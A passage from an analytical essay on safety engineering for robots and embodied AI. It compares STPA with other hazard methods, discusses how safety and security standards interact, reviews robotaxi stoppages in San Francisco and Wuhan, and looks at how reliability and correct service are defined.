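*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) provides better evidence. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, in which they had to identify safety requirements for the software.

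| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time needed | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The STPA groups reported more requirements than the others and took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. They still reported about a tenth more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. They used nearly all of their two hours, so the time limit may have cut their work short.

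The experiment is limited because its participants were beginners and it produced only three group reports for each method. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so they show the relative lengths of the lists but not how many real requirements every group missed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended safety assessment process for aircraft. When applied to a wheel-brake system, STPA revealed hazards that the older process had missed, especially in software, human factors and operations. STPA's own developers made the comparison, so it is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

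The claim of lower cost looks doubtful. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, rate STPA as high in cost and time, and fault trees and FMEA as low in both. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts. An early analysis might save money by avoiding a redesign, but the Stuttgart experiment did not measure that.

### Applications to machines with learned models

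In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied a modified STPA to a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Because the drone's neural network had no separate parts for functions such as steering and braking, they divided the mission into phases and tested each one. For obstacle avoidance, they placed a tree in the drone's path and varied the wind.

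| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2.25 metres a second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres a second | 95% |
| 9 metres a second | 55% |
| 18 metres a second | 40% |

Even in still air, when every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the 25-centimetre minimum. A success rate alone would not have shown this hazard, which is a good reason to define hazards before testing.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres a second. This conclusion is too generous, because they judged performance on sets of only 20 flights. A 95% success rate in such a set means one failure, and even a set with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. They planned extra training in wind but did not report its results.

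MammoBot, a research prototype from York, has two arms that support patients during breast X-rays, when staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. The patient or the radiographer can halt it by saying "stop", and a separate hardware emergency stop disables the motors. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA to examine unsafe commands from the robot's users, and a second method to examine errors in the flow of information. Many of the hazards they found came from poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings of the robot's state, without any component failing. They turned these findings into requirements that make safety less dependent on people acting at the right moment.

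No STPA of a VLA-driven robot appears to have been published. The closest work concerns robots that take instructions through a language model. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses a language model to check each command for hazards before the robot plans its movements. The model examines the task, the surroundings and the user for four categories of harm in each. This check also starts from hazards, but it covers only single commands and leaves out the feedback loops that are central to STPA.

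### Dependence on the analyst

Two teams can draw different control structures for the same robot and end up with different scenarios. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but the claim covers only the ways a command can be unsafe. The list of possible reasons for an unsafe command is open-ended, and an analyst who has never heard of forged lidar signals will probably leave them out.

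The method makes omissions easier to spot because each unsafe control action must link to a hazard and each hazard to a loss. Analysts can also catch some mistakes in a later step. If they wrongly draw a command as feedback, they will miss it in the third step but should find the same problem in the fourth, when they examine missing and late feedback.

It is unclear how much results vary between teams. The three STPA groups in Stuttgart reported similar shares of the requirements, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. But each group analysed a different system, so the experiment cannot show whether two groups would find the same hazards in the same system.

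Language models could reduce the work and suggest causes that a team has overlooked. But they are also a new source of error, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the tool that drafts the analysis. The control structure includes the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call. This precaution is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether the second analysis is complete.

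### The lack of probabilities

STPA produces scenarios without estimating how often they will occur, so it gives little help to a warehouse manager who can afford a self-cleaning lidar or a second sensor but not both. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but a collision caused by dirt and one caused by forgery involve the same loss, so they would rank equally.

Proponents of this view argue that probabilities suit random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The case shows how misleading a calculated figure can be, but a manager still has to choose, and without an estimate would have to guess.

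Analysts can add numbers after an STPA analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues measured success rates in different winds. Kou and colleagues mention a study of connected vehicles that combined STPA-SafeSec with a Bayesian network, a model that links the probabilities of causes and effects. Such additions need data that STPA does not supply.

### End-to-end models

An ordinary STPA of a self-driving car treats the whole learned model as a single box in the control structure. Kou and colleagues argue that this hides hazards inside the model. They look inside the model of a motorway driving system and extend the analysis to data collection, training and testing. This reveals problems that an analysis of the finished car would miss, such as badly chosen road scenes that bias the training data. However, their model has separate modules for perception, navigation and planning, and a VLA may have no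 such modules to examine.

Dividing the mission into phases, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did, avoids this difficulty but can leave the cause of a failure unexplained. They found that wind and failures were associated but could not explain why the network reacts to wind as it does, which the fourth step is supposed to establish.

A single box may be enough for the stop command. Leveson and Thomas's analysis can begin with just one controller, one command and one controlled process, and the limit on distance applies to the robot as a whole. *Physical AI* likewise holds that engineers must judge whether the integrated system meets safety standards under its operating conditions. In practice, it matters whether something outside the model can enforce the limit. According to *VLSA* (2025), most VLAs have no explicit means of enforcing limits while they run, so safety depends on the model's own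 output.

*VLA-Stem* (2026) tests an added layer that adjusts a VLA's movements around obstacles without retraining it. Across six simulated settings, the robot completed its task without a collision in 52.8% of attempts, compared with 23.7% for the best alternative safety method. Nearly half of the attempts with the layer still ended in a collision or an unfinished task.

Added checks also take time, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the delay can make a correct decision ineffective. In the warehouse, a check that delayed the stop command by more than 0.2 seconds would itself create an unsafe control action.

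### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can study the defences and choose a scenario they do not cover. An added radar, for example, helps only until the attacker deceives it too.

The worst-case rule addresses part of this objection. Analysts already assume that the false scan arrives just as the worker bends down, so they do not have to predict when an attacker will act. The speed limit of 1.2 metres a second would also protect against unforeseen delays of less than half a second, but an attacker who could delay the scans by a full second would defeat it.

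Whether half a second is a safe assumption depends on what attackers can do, which engineers cannot learn from a control diagram. Young and Leveson present STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security methods, and the warehouse robot shows why those methods are still needed. The robot's engineers can wait until the fourth step to study threats, but they then need people who know how attacks on sensors and networks work, and they have to repeat the step whenever the attacks or the defences change.

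## The view that safety and security should stay separate and be coordinated

A robot maker can put its experts on sensor and network attacks in one team with the safety engineers and give everyone the same method, or it can keep two teams that exchange information at agreed points. The main standards for vehicles and industrial machines fit the second arrangement. Supporters of separate teams agree that an attack can cause an accident, but they don't think this makes security a branch of safety.

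### Different evidence, experts and pace

Safety engineers generally try to keep the robot from harming people, while security engineers try to keep attackers from compromising it, so they collect different evidence. To show that the warehouse robot stops in time, safety engineers measure its braking distance and record how often its sensors fail over thousands of hours. Those results remain useful as long as the brakes, the floor and the amount of dust stay about the same. Security engineers search for weaknesses and try to break in, and a new attack can suddenly make their results obsolete. According to Menon and Vidalis, the two fields also use different techniques to assess threats and different criteria for accepting risk.

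They add that good practice in one field may not suit the other, and mention that safety engineers consider diversity and redundancy important. For instance, a safety engineer might back up the cable to an emergency stop button with a radio link, so that a single break cannot disable the button. But a security engineer would see the radio link as another way for an attacker to get in.

The two fields also work at different speeds. Safety approval covers a particular design, and any change to that design can call the approval into question. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the car industry presumes a vehicle is safe once it enters series production, and blames any later safety defect on faulty development or manufacturing. Security engineers, by contrast, expect people to find new weaknesses after release and want to fix each one quickly.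 Menon and Vidalis list this constant patching among the apparent conflicts between the fields.

A security patch can cause harm. Suppose the security team adds a check for forged scans that takes 0.25 seconds, slightly more than the 0.2 seconds the warehouse robot can spare. The check might pass every security test, but the robot now needs 1.275 metres to stop. If a worker is 1.2 metres away, the robot hits them at almost half a metre a second.

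### Agreed points of contact

The two teams could prevent this collision by sharing a limit on the delay that security checks may add. If the safety team sets that limit at 0.2 seconds for all checks together, the security team can patch within it without a full safety review each time.

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) turns this kind of exchange into a general method, the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). Assurance means building justified confidence that a system is safe or secure. Each team keeps its own process and experts, and the teams exchange information at set synchronisation points. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) divides the framework into two models, one for communicating risks and their effects across the two disciplines and one for the people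 involved, because their judgements can limit the possible technical solutions. The paper applies the framework to IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, and the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products.

Johnson and Kelly argue that unified methods understate real differences between safety and security in process, language and philosophy. They note that no unified method had been widely adopted, and attribute this mainly to such methods being unrealistic for complex projects. Low adoption is weak evidence for that, though, because a company that already has separate safety and security departments will tend to prefer a method that keeps both, even if a unified one would work better.

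A stronger argument is that engineers need the distinction to study how safety and security affect each other. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes the word *anbao* so that Chinese engineers can name this relation, interprets the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument. For the warehouse robot, the safety argument might be that the safety controller stops the motors whenever the lidar detects a person too close. If an outsider can change the controller's program, that argument fails, even though the braking tests behind it are still correct. Someone therefore has to mark the steps in the safety argument that depend on security, which is hard to do if safety and security are treated as one concept.

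SSAF's developers assumed a model-based design, in which engineers work from an explicit description of the system, and they say that other kinds of system need more work on the synchronisation points. This limitation matters for learned models because, although the warehouse robot's safety controller could have such a description, nobody has one for the inside of its VLA.

### How the standards divide the work

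Road vehicles have separate standards for different causes of harm. If the warehouse robot were a road vehicle, its problems would fall under three of them.

| Problem | Main standard | What the standard covers |
|---|---|---|
| The timing flaw | ISO 26262 | Malfunctions, including software defects |
| The dirty lidar window | ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies, including the limits of sensors |
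| A VLA that steers towards a worker although nothing has broken | ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies, including gaps in the specification |
| Forged lidar signals | ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks |

The division partly reflects the order in which engineers encountered the problems. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a vehicle as safe if it works exactly as designed. ISO 21448 was needed because a sensor can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. A separate standard for attacks, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in 2021.

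Other documents connect safety and security. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and Jadidbonab (2024) describe PAS 11281, a 2018 British code of practice on security risks that could compromise the safety of connected vehicles. They also cite two United Nations regulations that have made cybersecurity a legal matter for cars, buses and trucks. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 covers software updates, where the conflict over pace is most direct.

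Some events still fall under two standards. Deliberately smearing dirt on the lidar window falls under both ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448, and an attack that overloads the processor to trigger the timing flaw falls under both ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262. In either case, two teams could each reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

Industrial plants have a similar arrangement, with separate International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards for functional safety (IEC 61508) and security (IEC 62443). IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), gives guidance on applying them together. It covers guiding principles, life-cycle recommendations, and terms that the two fields define differently. The IEC says that other sectors that use both standards can apply the guidance too. For machinery, IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) covers security aspects of the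 control systems responsible for safety.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, now has cybersecurity requirements. IDEC, a supplier of automation equipment, lists a separate clause on cybersecurity among the additions in the revision. The 2025 edition of the standard's first part covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The requirements would therefore cover an intruder who raises a robot's speed limit, but probably not one who copies its production records. The standard thus leaves security matters that don't affect safety to security specialists.

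Documents on AI have not replaced this division. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI systems, provides information and sets no requirements. Feng and colleagues believe that it formalises the convergence of safety and security and departs decisively from their historical separation, which is a lot to read into a document of this type. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, an interim document that ISO must eventually convert into another type or withdraw.

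### Four ways the requirements can interact

Coordination is worthwhile only if safety and security requirements affect each other. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) classifies these interactions using four categories from a survey by Kriaa and colleagues.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | A requirement of one kind makes one of the other kind necessary | The safety controller can protect workers only if outsiders cannot rewrite its program |
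| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also improves the other | A check that rejects altered scans also rejects scans that electrical interference has corrupted |
| Antagonism | The requirements or measures conflict | A password on the stop button delays a worker with a trapped hand |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting stored customer addresses does not change how the robot brakes |

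Engineers can easily assume that the two requirements are independent, but they cannot establish this from the requirements alone, because it also depends on the computer layout. Even if the requirements are independent on one layout, they become antagonistic when the encryption runs on the processor that passes scans to the safety controller, because the encryption can keep that processor busy and trigger the timing flaw.

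Security measures can also create new faults. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives the example of a firewall that wrongly blocks messages from the system it is supposed to protect. Kolb and colleagues add that passwords protect patients' medical data but get in the way during emergencies. They also note that the connections engineers use to monitor a power plant's safety give hackers more ways to enter the plant's systems.

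### The locked door and the emergency stop

The standard example of antagonism between safety and security is a locked door. *Formal Safety and Security Assessment of an Avionic Architecture with Alloy* (2014) describes a room that holds data. The security policy keeps the door closed to protect the data, while the safety policy keeps it open so that people aren't trapped in a fire.

Kolb and colleagues point out that if the door unlocks whenever the fire alarm sounds, an attacker can set off the alarm to get in. A better solution is a door that opens freely from the inside but needs a key from the outside. This works because people escaping a fire and burglars usually approach from opposite sides, a fact that appears in neither policy. The designers needed to see both policies to find this solution, but they didn't need to merge fire safety with burglary prevention.

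An emergency stop raises a similar problem. Suppose a radio button can halt every robot in the warehouse, and an outsider can imitate its signal. A false stop can cut power to an arm and let it sink onto a worker, as in the hazard analysis of the stop command. Repeated false stops might also lead staff to disable the button. Accepting only authenticated signals would block the imitated ones, but an expired digital key could then block a genuine stop.

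Here, too, the engineers can separate the two situations. A wired button on each robot can work without identification, since anyone who misuses it has to stand next to the machine. The radio link can require authentication, and the robots can come to a controlled stop if valid signals cease. Someone who jams the radio can still halt the fleet and disrupt deliveries, but this should not injure anyone if the arms hold their loads. The warehouse and both groups of engineers should decide whether to accept that disruption.

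### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 takes a more unified approach than the standards. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III, under the heading "Safety and reliability of control systems", requires control systems that prevent hazardous situations. Its first three points deal with:

- outside influences, intended or unintended, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation;
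- faults in the control system's hardware or logic;
- errors in the control system's logic.

One clause therefore covers malicious attempts, hardware faults and logic errors, and it starts from the hazard, much as Leveson and Thomas do. *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, presents the reference to deliberate attempts as a clarification of an existing safety requirement.

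The wording still treats attacks differently from faults. Faults and logic errors "shall not lead to hazardous situations", without exception, but control systems have to withstand malicious attempts only if these are reasonably foreseeable, and only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". A manufacturer therefore needs someone who can judge what attackers are likely to try. It would be hard to argue that forged lidar signals are unforeseeable, since researchers have published work on them.

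Other parts of Annex III combine safety and security more fully. Section 1.1.9 requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. This record is an example of mutual reinforcement, because it helps security staff trace an intruder and safety staff identify a patch that slowed the brakes. For similar reasons, section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and safety software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload.

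The emergency stop problem also appears in Annex III. The stop must be available at all times and must stop the hazardous process without creating additional risks. For mobile machinery, manufacturers must also take steps, if necessary, to prevent unauthorised use of the controls. The law leaves designers to reconcile these requirements.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, section 1.2.1 forbids actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, whatever caused them. According to the European Parliament, the regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. The warehouse robot's safety controller would not fall into that category because it compares distances with a fixed limit, but a person detector that kept learning in service would.

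Controls, Drives & Automation's *Stay safe and get compliant* explains that manufacturers must comply from 20 January 2027, with no transition period. The EU still has separate security rules. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the cybersecurity of digital products in general. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, reported plans to vote on around 40 proposals for standards under that act during 2025. A robot maker in the EU may therefore be subject to both a hazard clause that covers attacks and a separate set of security rules.

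### The case for engineering them together

Luca Arnaboldi, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Birmingham, thinks safety and security should not be separate at all. In *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, Green reports his argument that a rock on the road affects a car the same way whether it fell there or somebody put it there. Arnaboldi attributes the division more to organisational habit than to logic. He wants engineers to assume that software will break and attacks will succeed, and to focus on keeping the system working when that happens.

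Part of his criticism applies only to poor coordination. He calls it a mistake to have safety and security teams "not talking to each other", and Johnson and Kelly would agree. They disagree with him about whether regular exchanges between two teams are enough.

Green also credits Arnaboldi with contributing to a formal proof that safety and security must be engineered together if a system is to stay dependable, but does not name the paper. It is probably *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025), the one recent publication on both subjects listed on the University of Birmingham's *Luca Arnaboldi* page. The paper uses a car's braking system as its example. It starts from the premise that carmakers often carry out the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat assessment of ISO/SAE 21434 separately. The resulting requirements may interact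 badly or be impossible to satisfy together.

Arnaboldi and colleagues assume a minimal logical framework for designing software-controlled machines and consider whether requirements remain satisfied as the system changes. From this they derive a classification of interactions, which they suggest can help designers who understand it, including those who don't use formal methods. The result is useful but much weaker than a proof that co-engineering is necessary, and there is no mention of such a proof in their summary of the paper.

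A limited version of the claim is easy to prove. Let S be the set of safety requirements and C the set of security requirements. It is possible that

S can be satisfied, C can be satisfied, but S and C together cannot.

The locked door shows this. S requires the door to be unlocked during a fire, and C requires it to be locked unless somebody has shown a valid badge. Each requirement is easy to satisfy alone, but the door cannot satisfy both if a fire starts and nobody has shown a badge. Even a careful team will miss this conflict if it checks only its own requirements.

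The proof assumes that a fire can occur when nobody has shown a badge, and that both teams have written their requirements precisely. It shows that somebody must check the two sets of requirements together, but not that one team must write both sets or that both should use one method. Two separate teams that exchange complete lists of requirements would meet the condition.

Complete lists can still be laborious to check. Even the revolving door that Pereira and colleagues analysed has 120 pairs of safety and security constraints to compare. Software can compare that many pairs, but some conflicts involve more than two requirements. For example, if two security checks each delay the warehouse robot's scans by 0.15 seconds, either one alone stays within the 0.2-second limit, but together they exceed it by 0.1 seconds. Comparing requirements in pairs would miss this conflict, but it could be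 caught by setting a shared limit on the total delay.

Changes after release are harder to handle. A design may satisfy both S and C when it is approved, but a later patch may satisfy C and violate S, as the 0.25-second check did. The teams therefore have to repeat the joint check for every patch that could affect a safety requirement. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues argue that safety standards assume developers fully know a system's context of use during development, and that this assumption no longer holds for systems that connect to others and adapt while in service. Contact points that two teams agreed on during development can become outdated in the same way.

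Researchers also widely agree that isolated assessments miss dangers. Feng and colleagues warn that such assessments can overlook risks from interactions among software, sensors and actuators. In *1.4 Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher argue that treating safety and security separately is no longer feasible, because engineers cannot assume that a safety system is immune to malware. Neither argument rules out two well-coordinated teams. But there are few good models of coordination. A UK government *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) found no examples of tools or practice for integrating work on safety and human factors with its "Secure by Design" approach. It also warned that unmanaged conflicts can introduce more safety and security failure modes.

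The safety and security teams need to coordinate more on some parts of the warehouse robot than on others. Its safety controller has a narrow task and a measurable time limit, so the teams can agree on a few numbers and work separately most of the time. Work on the VLA is harder to divide. If the security team retrains it to resist deceptive images, its movements in ordinary aisles may also change, because they depend on the same weights. Every security update to the VLA could therefore affect safety, and the safety team would have to repeat its tests each time.

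## The view that embodied AI needs a new joint definition of safety and reliability

A safety team needs a definition of a pass before it can repeat its tests on a retrained VLA. Safety and reliability can conflict, because stopping whenever a robot is in doubt makes it safer but can keep it from delivering every box. Some researchers conclude that embodied AI needs a definition that covers both, and several groups have proposed one.

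### Accidents in which nothing broke

Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* describes a navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

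Her second example is an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane on the runway, whenever the plane seemed to be in the air. The software did not register the landing, partly because the plane was skidding on water. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

In both cases the software followed its design. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property that arises from interactions among the parts, and that engineers should not treat it as a reliability problem.

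One reply is that the missile software was unreliable as well as unsafe. Avižienis and colleagues judge service by what a system is meant to do, and nobody meant to fire a live missile, so by their definition the software failed. Under that definition, a system can be reliable and unsafe only if people accept its harmful behaviour as correct service, and much of the dispute is about who specifies that service.

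One of the two specification checks in Leveson's lecture is that a command required in a given situation must not be hazardous in that situation. The warehouse robot's original task fails this check, because delivering a box requires driving forward even when a worker is in the aisle. If the engineers amend the task to "deliver the box, but wait while a person is in the path", waiting becomes correct service and no longer counts against the robot's reliability, so the better specification removes part of the conflict between safety and reliability.

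The other check is that a safe choice must always exist. For any command a and situation c, these must never both be true:

HP(h₁, a, c) and HNP(h₂, a, c)

HP means that giving the command causes a hazard, and HNP means that withholding it causes one. The hazards h₁ and h₂ can differ. If the command is "stop here", a self-driving car breaks the rule whenever stopping would block an ambulance and driving on would endanger a pedestrian. The designers then need to give the car another option, such as pulling into a side street.

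### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

Robotaxis have broken this rule on public roads several times. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

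Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. Sometimes a car asks for confirmation before it proceeds, a precaution the company introduced when its fleet was smaller. So many cars asked at once that day that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

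This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical case, a company can answer 80 requests a minute but 100 arrive, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. The cars have together blocked the city, even though each made a sensible choice. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent.

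The delays also took up emergency workers' time. At a public hearing in March 2026, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department said police had helped move Waymo cars at four or more junctions. One of her staff had waited on hold for nearly an hour. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that she called the responders "a default roadside assistance".

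A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted in traffic. Police reported a "system malfunction" and no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

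A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to the cars' lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum-risk" response in which each car stopped where it was. Several vehicles then rear-ended stopped robotaxis, and one passenger was stuck for almost two hours. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

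If the report is right, the Wuhan incident was a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Stopping may be low-risk for a single car that loses its connection, but it is much worse when a hundred cars do it on the same ring roads, and an assessment of one car would not reveal this. A draft Chinese standard completed that June would require cars to handle such situations with their own systems when communication or remote help fails.

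Even one stopped car can matter. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and had it moved to a nearby garage within minutes.

American regulators have changed their emphasis. At a forum earlier in 2026, a speaker from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described cars that stop in their lane for no apparent reason as "odd and annoying" rather than "genuinely unsafe". In a letter to developers that July, NHTSA (2026) called a driverless car that cannot safely interact with emergency crews "a danger to the general public". It classed this inability as a functional insufficiency, the term that ISO 21448 uses for danger without a malfunction. The two statements are compatible, because a stop that is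 merely annoying on an empty street can be dangerous in front of an ambulance. A developer therefore cannot tell from the stop alone whether it will be dangerous.

Making the cars less cautious would not be enough. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that on 6 November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing motorway traffic so that officers could clear debris. In the same month, another stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that the two passengers fled and the empty car reversed through a barrier. Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In a 2023 accident, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian it had just hit as it pulled over.

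*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) extends the point to robots, arguing that no response is safe in every situation. Like the warehouse robot with its arm raised above a worker, a robot that is balancing or supporting a person may cause harm if it stops at once. Depending on the task, it may need to put down its load, back away slowly or hand control to a person.

### No complete specification of correct service

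Engineers must define failure before they can count failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The definition has to cover unacceptable ways of reaching a result as well as wrong results. They also consider a system to be behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person for help.

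These choices can change a reliability figure considerably. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 trips with the following results:

- It delivers the box without incident 950 times.
- It delivers the box but passes within half a metre of a worker 30 times.
- It finds the box trapped under another and asks for help 15 times.
- It drops the box 5 times.

The robot's success rate depends on what counts as correct service, even if its behavior stays the same. If every delivery counts as correct, the robot succeeds on 98% of trips. If passing too close to a worker counts as a failure, the figure falls to 95%, and if asking for help also counts as correct, it rises to 96.5%. Somebody must then decide which requests for help were justified, because otherwise a robot could achieve perfect reliability by asking for help every time.

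Engineers can settle such questions in advance for a machine that repeats one task, but not for every sentence a person might say to a VLA. "Bring me the blue box from shelf four" does not specify the speed, the route, how near the robot may come to people, or what it should do if there are two blue boxes. A human colleague would fill these gaps with common sense, and the person giving the instruction probably hasn't thought about them.

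Ma and colleagues give examples in which the gap is physical. "Quickly grasp a fragile glass" may require an acceleration that friction cannot support, so the glass slips or breaks. "Push the object to the table edge" is reasonable when someone is clearing the table but dangerous if the object could fall on a person. They also cite research in which the steps of one complex instruction could be planned in sequence, in parallel or interleaved, each with different safety implications.

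A longer specification helps only up to a point. Koopman and Widen argue that there may be many very rare hazards, so a large share of the total danger would remain after engineers had dealt with the common ones. A learned model may also fail to notice that a detail matters if its training data lacked it. In their example, a car fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow clothing because too few people in its training data wore yellow. Some requirements may not exist yet because they depend on future court decisions.

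Burton's contract of assumptions and guarantees does not require a complete specification. In the warehouse, the contract can forbid the robot from moving towards a nearby person without defining the ideal way to fetch every box. That guarantee is enough for some safety claims but not for a claim about reliability in general, because a robot that never leaves its charging station also meets it.

Regulators face the same difficulty, because to write an objective test they must first say what the car should do, including when an ambulance approaches. NHTSA has begun work on performance standards for driverless cars that would meet a legal requirement for objectivity, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

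### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Specifying each part completely would not be enough either. Suppose the warehouse robot may drive past a standing worker 0.6 metres away, and may extend its arm by 0.7 metres when it is stationary and nobody is near. Each rule is safe by itself, but if the robot extends its arm while driving past, it hits the worker. Separate tests of the wheels and the arm would not reveal this problem.

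Ma and colleagues describe a more general version. They divide a robot's software into layers that interpret the instruction, plan the movement and control the motors. Each layer solves its own problem:

- The goal g* is the most suitable interpretation of the instruction.
- The path τ* is the cheapest way to reach g*.
- The motor commands u* follow τ* as well as possible.

All three can be the best available by their own measures and still lead to a collision, because those measures rarely include physical risk. Information also gets lost between layers. If a worker says "bring it quickly, but be careful, Anna is on crutches", the planner may receive only a shelf number and a high speed, with no way to recover the warning. The layer above the planner, in turn, has no way to check whether the chosen path is physically possible. A VLA combines interpretation and planning, but the motion control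 beneath it still receives only movements.

Ma and colleagues argue from this that embodied AI has many failures that neither language-model security research nor control engineering explains. Security researchers examine whether someone can trick the model into a bad answer, but a robot can also do harm when nobody has tricked it. Control engineers examine whether the machine follows its commands stably, which it may do perfectly even when a command is dangerous. A command's results also depend on friction, weight and contact, so nobody can certify it once and for all.

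The claim is right about the two fields taken separately, but it is less new than it sounds. Leveson's examples already include systems that are unsafe even though their parts work, and STPA examines the interactions that worry Ma and colleagues. Language adds an open-ended source of goals and leaves much of their meaning unstated. The argument also doesn't rule out combining safe parts safely. For example, a safety controller can keep the whole robot below a fixed speed near people whatever the other layers do, provided its measurements are correct.

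### Definitions based on risk and constraints

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. Risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", so the limit depends on society's judgement. ISO 26262 applies this definition to malfunctions, and ISO 21448 to functional insufficiencies.

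UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a system as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable according to a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard also counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. It strongly recommends adding up the risks, whereas Koopman and Widen observe that carmakers using ISO 26262 tend to examine hazards one at a time. If 50 separate hazards each cause one serious injury per 100 million hours, together they cause one every 2 million hours.

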